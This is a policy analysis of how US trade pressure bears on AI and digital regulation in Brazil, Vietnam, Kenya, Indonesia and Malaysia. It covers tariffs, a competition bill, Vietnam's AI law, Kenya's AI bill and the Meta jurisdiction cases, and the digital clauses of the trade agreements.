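| Confidential court orders to remove posts and profiles | Unreasonable; one ground for the tariff |
| Fines, frozen accounts and a site block for disobeying them | Unreasonable; one ground for the tariff |
| Pix | Unfair to US payment companies; one ground for the tariff |
| Supreme Court ruling on platform liability | No finding "at this time" |
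| Limits on transfers of personal data | No finding "at this time" |
| AI bill | Not among the announced findings |
| Digital competition bill | Not among the announced findings; 20 members of Congress later asked USTR to act |

The words "at this time" leave USTR free to return to the ruling later. Brazil's lawmakers could also see what kind of rule USTR might take up next.

Brazil argued that its courts treat domestic and foreign companies alike, and that Section 301 does not apply just because the most visible companies in an industry are American. It added that the orders against X had protected a police investigation after people used the platform to publish officers' personal data and threaten their families. These arguments are a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but a weaker one to the complaint that some orders applied worldwide, since those orders affected what people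 outside Brazil could read.

On 15 July 2026, USTR imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods after an investigation with two hearings and more than 360 public comments (USTR, 2026). Agency head Jamieson Greer listed three examples, starting with the punishment of technology companies "for refusing to censor political speech". The duties took effect on 22 July, according to EY's *USTR issues Notice of Action imposing 25% Section 301 tariffs* (2026).

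Price reports that the tariff exempted coffee, beef, oranges and orange juice, some energy products and aircraft parts. The exemptions protected American shoppers and manufacturers from higher prices, but they also covered some of Brazil's best-known exports. The threat is therefore weaker than the headline rate suggests, because the US government can hurt Brazil only as far as it is willing to raise prices at home.

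American opinion was divided too. In written comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told USTR that its members wanted "negotiated commitments" from Brazil. At a hearing on 6 July, St. Louis (2026), of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the case a "fig leaf" for political sanctions. In its *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043*, Public Citizen listed the rulings on platform liability among the real reasons for the sanctions and argued that Trump was promoting the deregulatory agenda of large technology companies. The trade balance does not easily explain the case, because the United States has had a goods trade surplus with Brazil every year since 2008, according to the Brazilian government.

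The tariffs gave President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva something to campaign on before the October 2026 election. He blamed them on his main rival, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, who had recently visited Washington. Lula's response also focused on the attack on Pix, which is popular, according to Covington's *Results of US Section 301 Investigation into Brazil* (2026). Pressure from Washington therefore made it politically risky for Lula to be seen giving way, at least on subjects voters cared about.

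### The competition bill that went ahead

The digital competition bill, PL 4675/25, would let Brazil's competition authority, Cade, impose special obligations on the largest digital companies without first proving that they broke the law, which it normally has to do. Cade could designate a company as having "systemic relevance" and then require it, for example, to let rival services connect to its own. The government sent the bill to Congress in September 2025, during the US investigation.

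The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) lists Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft as companies the rules could cover. The bill could therefore affect AI, since Alphabet and Meta train their own models, and Microsoft and Amazon sell other developers' models through their clouds. Cade had already used its ordinary powers in January 2026 to order Meta to suspend a policy that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

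On 24 July 2026, two days after the tariff took effect, news outlets reported that twenty Republican members of the House of Representatives had sent USTR a letter about this bill. They considered it discriminatory and wanted the administration to act against it, according to ISTOÉ's *EUA criticam lei digital brasileira* (2026). Neves (2026), in *Republicanos pressionam Trump a reagir contra projeto brasileiro que regula big techs*, adds that they asked for the bill to become part of the trade negotiations.

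The letter came when Brazil's government had much to lose, and at first the pressure seemed to work. On 3 August, Silva (2026) reported in *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* that the government had paused the bill because of US tariff threats, opposition manoeuvres and industry lobbying. In *Brazil Narrows Big Tech Bill, Cuts Who It Covers*, published the same day, Silva (2026) described new combined criteria that covered fewer companies.

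Lula won the presidential runoff on 25 October. Within a week, the government wanted the bill passed by December, according to *Brazil Pushes Big Tech Rules Before Year-End* (The Rio Times, 2026). *House to vote on Big Tech rules* (Ribeiro, 2026) explained on 17 November that the rapporteur, Aliel Machado, still needed a deal with the "Big Center", a bloc of parties that trade their votes for favours and decide most close votes. The Chamber had still not voted on 1 December, when *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) reported growing trade pressure from Washington. The Chamber passed the bill on 3 December and sent it to the Senate.

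The bill's supporters defeated several amendments that would have severely weakened it. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* lists them. Bia Kicis, from Bolsonaro's party, wanted to require Cade to convict a company before designating it, which would have prevented Cade from acting in advance. Lucas Redecker wanted Congress to have the final say on each designation, which would have let companies lobby 594 legislators. Adriana Ventura wanted to limit Cade to the obligations listed in the text.

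But the version that passed was weaker than the government's original. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's Big Tech bill clears the House, minus some teeth* (2026) describes the new regime as "slower, narrower, and harder to trigger". When Cade orders a company to connect rivals' services, the company may charge for it, because the Chamber rejected an attempt by the left-wing party PSOL to remove that right. A high enough price could make the duty useless to a small competitor. The companies and the Big Center wanted similar changes, so it is hard to say how much of the weakening was for Washington's benefit.

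### The AI bill's slower progress

The AI bill went to a special committee of the Chamber in 2025, with the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, without mentioning the United States. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the Chamber had to talk to the Senate first.

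The rapporteur had not finished a report, so the Chamber had no official version to compare with the Senate's, and it was too early to say which clauses the deputies would weaken. By 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Meanwhile, deputies moved ahead with smaller bills. In June a Chamber committee approved a bill giving consumers of AI rights, including human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In August the science and technology committee backed a bill to apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Deputies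 were evidently willing to regulate AI in some form during the tariff dispute.

The two main bills differ in ways that help explain their progress:

| | AI bill | Digital competition bill |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Senate | Federal government |
| Who bears the cost | Foreign developers and many Brazilian companies | Mainly a few very large foreign companies |
| Brazilians who might gain | People affected by AI decisions; authors and publishers | Local competitors and businesses that sell through platforms |
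| Specific American objection | None in USTR's announced findings | Letter from 20 members of Congress |
| Position in early December 2026 | No Chamber vote | Passed by the Chamber; now in the Senate |

### Why one bill moved first

American pressure was probably not the main cause of the delay, because the competition bill was more exposed to it and did not stall. US lawmakers had named that bill, its targets were American companies, and Brazilian exports already faced a tariff. Lula also signed a law on children's online safety in September 2025, while the 50 percent tariff was in force. That law lets the authorities fine companies up to R$50 million per violation and requires foreign companies to have a legal representative in Brazil. It followed a public outcry over the sexualisation of children on social media, which shows how quickly Brazil's Congress could act on technology when voters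 were angry.

American pressure could still have slowed the AI bill indirectly. A government that expects retaliation for each new digital law may choose to pursue one at a time, and Lula's government chose the competition bill. It paused that bill soon after the tariff took effect, which also fits this explanation. But the AI bill had been in the Chamber for more than a year by then, so the tariff can't explain the earlier delay.

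The election explains much of the timing between July and October. Deputies were campaigning for their own seats and had little to gain from a vote on a complicated bill. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) presents Aguinaldo Ribeiro's continued work on such subjects during the campaign as notable. But the election was over by the end of October, and the Chamber took up only one of the two bills, so it had another reason to delay the AI bill.

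Copyright is a stronger candidate, because Brazilian interests conflict over it. A musician wants to be paid, while a startup training a Portuguese-language model may be unable to pay thousands of rights holders. Foreign developers can argue on the startup's behalf and save themselves much larger sums. The dispute continued in August 2026, when Congress's advisory council on communication debated whether developers should pay journalists and other content producers, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026).

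Concern about the cost to Brazilian companies goes beyond copyright. The AI bill would apply to hospitals, employers and software companies across the country, whereas few Brazilian companies are large enough to fall under the competition bill. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reported in June that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the AI bill's rapporteur, wanted Congress to prioritise tax incentives for data centres, though not as part of that bill. Because he wants to attract investment, he has reason to be careful with rules that might deter investors.

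The effect of company lobbying is harder to isolate because companies lobby through these other disputes. A developer that opposes the copyright chapter can quote Brazilian startups, and one that opposes risk assessments can quote Brazilian manufacturers. Silva's report on the competition bill lists industry lobbying among the causes of the August pause, but the Chamber later passed the bill. Lobbying therefore seems to have done more to narrow that bill than to stop it. It may be more effective against the AI bill, where the companies have more local allies.

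A less visible obstacle is the order in which the two houses vote. Under Brazil's constitution, a bill that the second house changes goes back to the first, which can accept or reject the changes. The AI bill started in the Senate, so if the deputies removed the payments to authors, the senators could restore them. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reports that Motta made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate. The competition bill came from the government and therefore started in the Chamber, so deputies could pass it knowing that any Senate changes would come back to them.

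The AI bill's delay most likely resulted from the copyright dispute, the cost to Brazilian companies and the need for the Senate's agreement, with the election adding several months. American pressure probably mattered less for this bill than for the competition bill, though it may have left the government less willing to fight. Evidence that American negotiators asked for changes to the AI bill in their private talks with Brazil would change this assessment, but neither side has published a record of those talks.

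If the Senate passes the competition bill and USTR responds with a new tariff, deputies will have a clearer idea of how Washington might retaliate if they impose obligations on American AI developers. For now, the ANPD, Cade and the Supreme Court are making Brazil's rules for those companies case by case, under laws that Brazil's Congress wrote for other purposes.

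## Vietnam's AI law and Kenya's draft

Vietnam moved much faster than Brazil. A draft AI law was circulating on 6 October 2025, and the National Assembly passed the final version on 10 December, with nearly 91 percent of 434 lawmakers in favour, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*. The law took effect on 1 March 2026. Kenya's Senate has a bill that Schwab and colleagues count among the most demanding on AI providers in the 20 jurisdictions they studied. A committee has advised the Senate to drop it. Both texts could apply to foreign developers, but it is much less clear how either country would make those developers comply.

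### What Vietnam requires

Vietnam's AI law covers Vietnamese and foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in the country, according to the English text published by the government's news portal (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It exempts AI used only for defence, security and cryptography. Under the law, a developer builds or trains a model or system and controls its technical design, a provider offers a system under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its work. OpenAI is both the developer and the provider of ChatGPT, while a Hanoi hospital that uses it to sort patients would be a deployer.

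Providers must put each system in one of three classes before launch:

- High-risk systems could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or national security.
- Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or looking at something AI made.
- Low-risk systems are all the rest.

The provider of a medium- or high-risk system must prepare a file explaining the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks its risk management, data quality, records and human oversight. An outside body must assess some systems on a list the prime minister draws up. Providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves.

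An ordinary chatbot would probably be medium-risk, so its provider would mainly have to tell users that they are talking to AI and put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio and video. The government issued Decree 142 on 30 April 2026 to fill in the law's details. Under the decree, providers classify AI systems rather than models, except where a model is a component of a specific system, index.vn reports. Most duties therefore apply at the application level. The main exception is that a developer must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities.

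A clause on national AI infrastructure could matter more to foreign developers than any of this paperwork. Important AI applications in essential sectors, again as listed by the prime minister, must run on that infrastructure. It can include privately owned data centres, but a developer that serves its model only from servers abroad could lose customers for those applications.

### What Vietnam dropped from its drafts

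The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), the draft of 6 October, was considerably tougher on foreign companies than the final law:

| | Draft of 6 October 2025 | Law of 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Activities anywhere that affect Vietnam's market or users | AI activities in Vietnam |
| General-purpose models | Defined, along with their "systemic risk" | Not defined |
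| Foreign providers of high-risk systems | All need an authorised representative | All need a legal contact point; only those needing outside certification must have a representative or commercial presence |
| Vietnamese importers of foreign systems | Must check that systems conform | No such category |
| People affected by a high-risk decision | Can ask for an explanation of it | Get general information on how the system works |
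| Social scoring by the state or companies | Banned if it leads to unfair treatment in unrelated settings | Not on the list of prohibited acts |

A National Assembly of Vietnam draft dated four days later still covered activities abroad that affect users in Vietnam, but the final law dropped those words. The narrower reach may change little in practice. A company that sells subscriptions to people in Hanoi is arguably providing AI in Vietnam wherever its servers are, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Decree 142 as covering foreign entities.

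Weakening the local-representative rule was a bigger concession. The October draft would have made the representative responsible for carrying out the provider's duties. The final law requires only a "legal point of contact" for most high-risk systems and does not make that contact liable for anything. It also drops importers, another local party that regulators could have held responsible.

The draft decree released for consultation in February 2026 would have restored a stricter rule requiring local operations, but the prime minister left it out of the signed text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the decree does not clarify how the remaining rule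 on representatives applies to services sold from abroad.

MLex reports that lawmakers also removed penalties based on a company's revenue. This may have been the most valuable change for a frontier developer, because such penalties, unlike fixed fines, grow with the company's revenue.

The drafts do not show who wanted these changes. Foreign companies gained from most of them, but Vietnamese startups also benefit from lower fines and less paperwork. Removing the right to an explanation and the ban on social scoring probably helped Vietnam's own agencies, banks and employers more than it helped OpenAI. Foreign pressure alone is therefore unlikely to explain the changes.

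### Incidents, penalties and deadlines

A serious incident causes or threatens significant harm to such things as life, health, property, human rights or public order. Tilleke & Gibbins report that providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours for urgent incidents or five working days for others, and a follow-up within 15 days. The duty applies to systems in every risk class. These deadlines are looser than those in earlier drafts of the decree, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

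Companies can keep source code and model parameters out of their routine filings, but once something has gone wrong, inspectors can demand system logs and training data to find the cause. The authorities can also order a company to suspend or recall the system.

The law allows administrative penalties and criminal prosecution but leaves the amounts to the government. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and can then ask the provider or developer to repay it. A patient harmed by an American system can therefore claim from a hospital in Hanoi without suing in California. The hospital risks never recovering the money, unless it negotiated a contract that protects it.

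Systems already running on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if they are used in health, education or finance. The authorities can suspend a system earlier if it threatens serious harm. It is unclear whether a chatbot that was available before March 2026 counts as a new system when its developer replaces the underlying model, which frontier developers do several times a year.

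No penalty under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026. The slow rollout is enough to explain this. Companies are supposed to file classifications and incident reports on a government portal, where the ministry will also publish how it handled violations, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. But in early June, three months after the law took effect, Tilleke & Gibbins found that the portal had not opened and the ministry had announced no formal alternative.

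The prime minister's list of high-risk systems was also late. The prime minister's Decision No. 33 took effect on 15 August with its own transition periods. It is probably the list, since Morrison Foerster names it alongside the AI law and Decree 142.

### Kenya's bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill appeared on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The digest mentions worries about jobs, original academic and creative work, and children's use of AI. The bill would create an AI Commissioner, an independent regulator who could inspect premises, demand information, issue enforcement notices and impose fines.

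The Commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk and ban the highest. High-risk systems would include those used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration, so a chatbot that advises farmers could qualify. The law firm Oraro has set out the clauses one by one. The main duties are:

- Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment.
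- They must keep records of training datasets, inputs, outputs and performance for at least five years.
- They must get explicit consent from people whose image or voice a high-risk system generates or manipulates, and label the result.
- Providers of high-risk systems must send the Commissioner a compliance report every year.
- Anyone whose system is likely to affect employment must assess the job losses and help to reduce the harm, for example through retraining.

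The Commissioner would also keep a public register of high-risk systems, but none of the clauses requires a provider to apply for a licence before launch. Surprisingly for such a demanding bill, they also contain no duty to report serious incidents or to appoint a local representative, and no statement that the law applies to companies abroad. The definition of a provider is broad enough to include OpenAI, but a foreign company could dispute whether the law applies to it.

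Offences such as deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment carry a maximum penalty of a KES 5 million fine (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Directors and officers who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) also mentions a separate AI Authority and fines based on a percentage of turnover, but neither is in the Senate's digest or in Oraro's clauses.

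These penalties are badly matched to the companies the bill covers. The largest fine is less than one-hundredth of what X paid to get back into Brazil, and far below the cost of retraining workers across Kenya. A frontier developer could treat the fine as a minor expense, but it could put a Nairobi startup out of business. The startup's directors also face a greater risk of arrest because they live in Kenya.

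### Objections to the bill and replies

The Senate's technology committee made much the same point about local companies when it rejected the bill in October 2026. According to Ngugi, the committee thought that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would push Kenyan developers out of a young market. Many of these developers are low-margin startups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health, lending or education.

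The five-year record of training datasets would be especially hard for Kenyan startups that build on somebody else's model, because they usually have no access to the data used to train it. They could ask the foreign developer for records, but they have little to offer in return. The duty could therefore fall mostly on frontier developers' Kenyan customers, even though it appears to target the developers.

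Oraro, by contrast, called the punishments reasonable and proportionate. It objected to the regulator's powers, warning that the Commissioner's work could overlap with that of the data protection and cybercrime authorities, and that inspecting training data could breach data protection law. Oraro also wanted clear definitions of the four risk levels, because companies can't plan around a phrase like "moderate risks".

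*Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, an opinion piece in The Standard, backed firm rules on deepfakes but proposed exempting startups with turnover below KES 100 million (about $775,000) from full compliance audits. This would address much of the committee's objection while keeping the bill. But the threshold would have to be based on worldwide turnover, or a large foreign developer with few paying customers in Kenya could qualify as a startup.

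The case for acting now is that automated decisions already affect Kenyans. Digital lenders score borrowers using their transaction histories and phone data, and the central bank's 2022 rules for those lenders do not regulate algorithmic decision-making. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* describes the bill as an attempt to fill gaps in science and data protection laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. Ngugi accepts the committee's worry about startups but argues that rejecting the bill leaves the original problem unsolved.

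Campaigners have also gone to court, arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens privacy and equality. On 6 February 2026, shortly before the bill appeared, the High Court issued an order in response to their urgent petition, iAfrica reported.

*Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation come after a national policy. The recommendation does not formally end the bill, which had reached second reading without a recorded vote, according to the bill tracker in Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). But the Senate is unlikely to pass a bill that its own specialists oppose.

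### How Kenyan courts reached Meta

Kenyan judges had meanwhile begun to decide whether a foreign technology company with no Kenyan office is subject to Kenyan law, which the bill leaves open. Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging exploitation and dismissal for trying to organise a union. Meta asked the employment court to remove it from the case, arguing that it was not resident or trading in Kenya. The court refused in February 2023.

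More than 180 moderators brought a second case that March, after Sama decided to stop moderating and Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. They alleged that Sama dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel refused to consider them for jobs. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya provisionally found that Meta was their main employer and Sama its agent. In interim orders, Ongaya barred the companies from ending the moderators' contracts during the case and told Meta to provide medical and psychological care.

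Meta appealed the jurisdiction rulings in both cases. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeals on 20 September 2024, so the claims could go to trial in Kenya. The moderators had an advantage over the Nigerian regulator that struggled to tie Facebook Nigeria to Meta, because they had used Meta's systems and applied its rules every day. This is good evidence that Meta controlled their work.

The moderators won on jurisdiction, but settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. A psychiatrist later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them, according to evidence filed in the case. By mid-2025, three years after Motaung sued, the courts had ordered interim protection and care but had not awarded damages.

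A third case is closer to a dispute over what an AI model does. In April 2025 the High Court accepted jurisdiction over a claim that Facebook's algorithms had promoted posts inciting violence during the war in Ethiopia. The father of one claimant, Abrham Meareg, was a chemistry professor who died after he was attacked in Facebook posts. The claimants want Meta to pay about $2.4 billion into funds for victims and to change how Facebook recommends posts. Engineers designed the software abroad and much of the harm happened in Ethiopia, so the ruling suggests that Kenyan courts will hear more than disputes over employment contracts signed in Nairobi.

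### The workers who labelled data for OpenAI

Sama also had contracts with OpenAI. From late 2021, its staff in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could train a filter for its models. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

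In July 2023 four former data labellers petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate their working conditions and regulate such outsourced work. They described psychological harm and poor support, much as Facebook's moderators had. But a petition is a request to legislators and can't produce an order against OpenAI, and the labellers do not appear to have received any payment through it.

If the Sama staff who worked for OpenAI sued, the moderators' cases against Meta would help them bring OpenAI before a Kenyan court. They would still have to prove that OpenAI controlled their work closely enough to count as their employer, or that it owed them a duty of care on some other basis. OpenAI could reply that it bought a service from Sama, which hired, supervised and paid the staff. The moderators had to overcome the same argument from Meta.

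### An unreported incident in each country

Suppose a Californian company launches a new chatbot in Vietnam and Kenya after May 2026. It has no office, staff or bank account in either country. The chatbot tells several people in each country the wrong dose for a common medicine, and they end up in hospital. The company finds the conversations in its logs but doesn't tell anyone.

| | Vietnam | Kenya today | Kenya under the bill |
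|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Within 72 hours or five working days | None, unless personal data leaked | None in the clauses Oraro sets out |
| Investigator | Ministry of Science and Technology | Data Protection Commissioner, if data leaked | AI Commissioner, for example after a complaint |
| Local contact | Only if the chatbot is high-risk | No AI rule | No AI rule |
| Possible sanctions | Suspension, recall, fine or prosecution | Damages, if patients sue | Up to KES 1 million for withholding a required report; up to KES 5 million for skipping a high-risk assessment |
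| If the company has no local assets | Block access; pursue local deployers | Seek to enforce a damages award abroad | The same; no express power to block |

In Vietnam the company has clearly broken the law, because the reporting duty covers every risk class and the chatbot is too new for the transition period. The ministry would first have to find out, which is hard because a hospital may not know that its patient followed a chatbot's advice, and only the company can see all the conversations. If the ministry does find out, it can demand logs and order the company to suspend the chatbot. But for a medium-risk system, it would have no local contact to serve with the order.

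The company could ignore a fine. Other Vietnamese laws might add penalties, but they would face the same problem. LuatVietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) lists fines the government set on 19 August, which could apply if the incident also exposed patients' data. Another decree, in the official gazette Công báo (2026), covers suspending information systems and revoking domain names, but revoking a Vietnamese domain would not affect a company that uses a .com address.

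Vietnam would therefore probably have to fall back on blocking access, and it has used its control of the networks against foreign platforms before. In early 2020, state telecoms companies slowed Facebook's traffic for about seven weeks until the company agreed to restrict more posts critical of the state, Reuters reported. In May 2025 the government ordered internet providers to block Telegram. How much the threat of a block would matter to the AI developer depends on how many Vietnamese subscribers it has.

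In Kenya the company has not broken any AI-specific duty by staying silent. The Data Protection Act of 2019 covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Kenya and requires them to report certain data breaches within 72 hours, but a wrong dose is not a data breach. The bill in its present form would only partly close this gap. The Commissioner could investigate a complaint and demand records, and refusing might count as obstruction, which carries a fine of up to KES 1 million (about $7,700). The original failure to report would still be lawful unless later regulations required it.

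The injured Kenyans could sue for damages, and the Meta rulings improve their chances of having a Kenyan court hear the case. If they won, they would have to enforce the judgment in California, where the company has its money. California's courts can enforce foreign judgments for damages under a state statute that excludes fines and other penalties. A patient could therefore collect damages even though a Kenyan or Vietnamese regulator could not collect a fine, provided the California court accepted that the Kenyan court had a proper basis for jurisdiction over the company.

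## Indonesia, Malaysia and trade commitments to the United States

Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States on 26 October 2025. Indonesia signed a similar one on 19 February 2026, less than three weeks after it restored access to Grok. Neither country had a general AI law at the time. Both agreements could still limit a future one, because their commitments cover whole categories of government measures, such as taxes on digital services or demands for source code, regardless of when a government adopts them.

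If Indonesia's communications ministry drafted an AI law in 2028, with the agreement in force, its lawyers would have to check each article against the agreement. A breach could bring American tariffs on goods unrelated to AI, such as shoes or palm oil. Neither agreement sets up a dispute tribunal. A government that thinks the other has broken a promise must seek consultations "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. The US government would therefore judge for itself whether the AI law was acceptable, and a cautious ministry might drop an article that the agreement allows.

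### What the digital clauses cover

The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) bars Malaysia from imposing digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". Indonesia accepted the same wording. The US Trade Representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, omits the condition about discrimination, which makes the promise sound broader. However, *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a comparison of ten such agreements by the American technology lobby CCIA, concludes that the tax clauses "do not prohibit digital taxation outright".

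Malaysia has taxed online services since January 2020, according to SoyaCincau (2025), and it could tax every chatbot subscription at the same rate. A levy on AI companies with more than $10 billion in worldwide revenue would be riskier because it would fall mostly on American companies, which could call that discrimination "in fact".

Each country also made a separate promise about payments by technology companies. Malaysia agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud providers to pay 6 percent into a domestic fund, though it could still charge Huawei or Alibaba. The change helps the cloud companies that resell frontier models. It is less clear whether a company that sells only a chatbot counts as a social media or cloud provider.

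The *Agreement between the United States of America and the Republic of Indonesia* bars Indonesia from requiring American "platform services" to support domestic news organisations through paid licences, profit-sharing or sharing of user data. CCIA found no such clause in the other nine agreements. The agreement does not define "platform services". If the term covers chatbots, Indonesia could not make their American developers pay newspapers for training data, as Brazil's bill would. It could still make developers pay novelists and musicians, and newspapers could still sue for copyright infringement. Indonesia also agreed to clarify that certain copyright exceptions do not unreasonably harm rights holders, which would make it harder to interpret those exceptions as covering all AI training.

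The data clauses also bind Indonesia more tightly than Malaysia. Both countries must allow business data to move across "trusted borders" with appropriate protection, though neither agreement defines which borders are trusted. Indonesia must also recognise American data protection as adequate and refrain from requiring companies to process data onshore, "particularly in the financial space", provided its regulators have immediate and complete access to data held abroad. That promise would make it hard for Indonesia to copy Vietnam's rule that important AI applications run on national infrastructure. Because the promise concerns where data may go rather than how it is used, Indonesia could still order a company to stop training a model on people's posts without a proper legal basis, as Brazil's regulator did with Meta.

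Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia may make an American company hand over source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. Both may still demand source code for a specific investigation or court case, and the ban does not apply to government procurement. Malaysia negotiated four further exceptions. For example, it can require access to software that runs critical infrastructure, and it can make a company change its code to comply with the law.

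The exception for investigations fits AI poorly. It covers source code and any algorithm "expressed in that source code", but much of what a model can do depends on its trained parameters, which are numbers rather than code. An American developer could argue that the ban protects these parameters as proprietary knowledge and that the exception does not cover them. A regulator could reply that demanding evidence after an accident is not a condition for doing business, so the ban does not apply. Indonesia and Malaysia could avoid the argument by asking for test results and access to run their own tests, which most regulators would also find more useful than a copy of the model.

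The broadest promise is to refrain from measures that discriminate against American digital services. Unlike the tax clause, it omits the words "in law or in fact". The omission helps a government that wants to put safety duties on models above a computing threshold, even if most of their developers are American. Malaysia's agreement also has a footnote confirming the country's "right to regulate in the public interest", while Indonesia's has no equivalent. The footnote would help Malaysia defend a safety rule that applied to all companies, but it probably wouldn't excuse one that applied only to American companies.

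### Which AI rules would conflict with the agreements

The table applies these clauses to rules that governments elsewhere have adopted or proposed. The answers are interpretations of the text, and the US government might interpret it differently.

| Possible AI rule | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Block any service that makes sexual deepfakes | No conflict | No conflict |
| Require risk assessments and incident reports | No conflict | No conflict |
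| Require foreign developers to name a local representative | Probably no conflict | Arguable, since domestic companies would not need one |
| Demand source code from every developer before launch | Conflict | Conflict |
| Demand source code for a specific investigation | No conflict | No conflict |
| Keep customers' data on local servers | Likely conflict | Conflict, if regulators have full access to data abroad |
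| Tax all AI subscriptions at one rate | No conflict | No conflict |
| Tax only the largest AI companies | Likely conflict | Likely conflict |
| Make chatbots pay news publishers | No specific clause | Conflict, if chatbots are "platform services" |

Most of the safety duties in Vietnam's law and Brazil's bill would therefore be compatible with these trade commitments. The conflicts are mainly over money and where data is stored. Indonesia and Malaysia could also keep blocking services, as they did with Grok, provided they treated companies alike. CCIA, which wants stronger limits on governments, lists only Bangladesh as having made a commitment on government restrictions of online content, and only Cambodia as having promised not to introduce an unreasonable competition regime for digital markets. Malaysia and Indonesia could still pass a bill like Brazil's.

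Indonesia also promised to publish draft regulations, consult the public and consider comments from both Indonesians and foreigners. This would give American developers and Indonesian critics of the ministry a formal chance to object to an AI rule before it took effect. The critics could also cite the promise if officials issued another takedown decree without consultation.

### Dealings with other countries

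Malaysia must "consult" the United States before it enters a new digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests, while Indonesia need only "communicate" with it. Neither requirement gives the United States a veto. Jordan accepted a harsher version, under which the United States may terminate its whole agreement with Jordan if Jordan signs such a deal.

A separate clause on trade agreements in general does carry a penalty. If Malaysia or Indonesia signs a new bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises essential American interests, and consultations fail, the United States may end its own agreement with that country and restore the higher tariff it announced in April 2025. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations' digital agreement is regional rather than bilateral, so on a plain reading this penalty would not apply to it.

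The chapter on economic security may be the biggest threat to either country's bargaining position with American developers. If the United States restricts a good or service from a third country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia's agreement requires it to adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. Indonesia has a similar duty when it and the United States have identified a shared concern.

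If Washington banned Chinese AI services, it could therefore ask both countries to do the same. If they agreed, they would lose some of the cheap alternatives that let them bargain with OpenAI or Google. They would have grounds to refuse, since both clauses refer to a "shared" concern, and downloading a free Chinese model may not count as importing a service. But if they refused, the United States could raise tariffs on their exports.

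### What remains after the Supreme Court ruling

On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president's emergency powers did not authorise tariffs. The ruling removed the legal basis for the 19 percent "reciprocal" rate that the United States had offered both countries. It also weakened the threat to restore the April 2025 tariffs, which relied on the same powers. It did not cancel the agreements, because it concerned the president's authority and not the promises the other governments had made.

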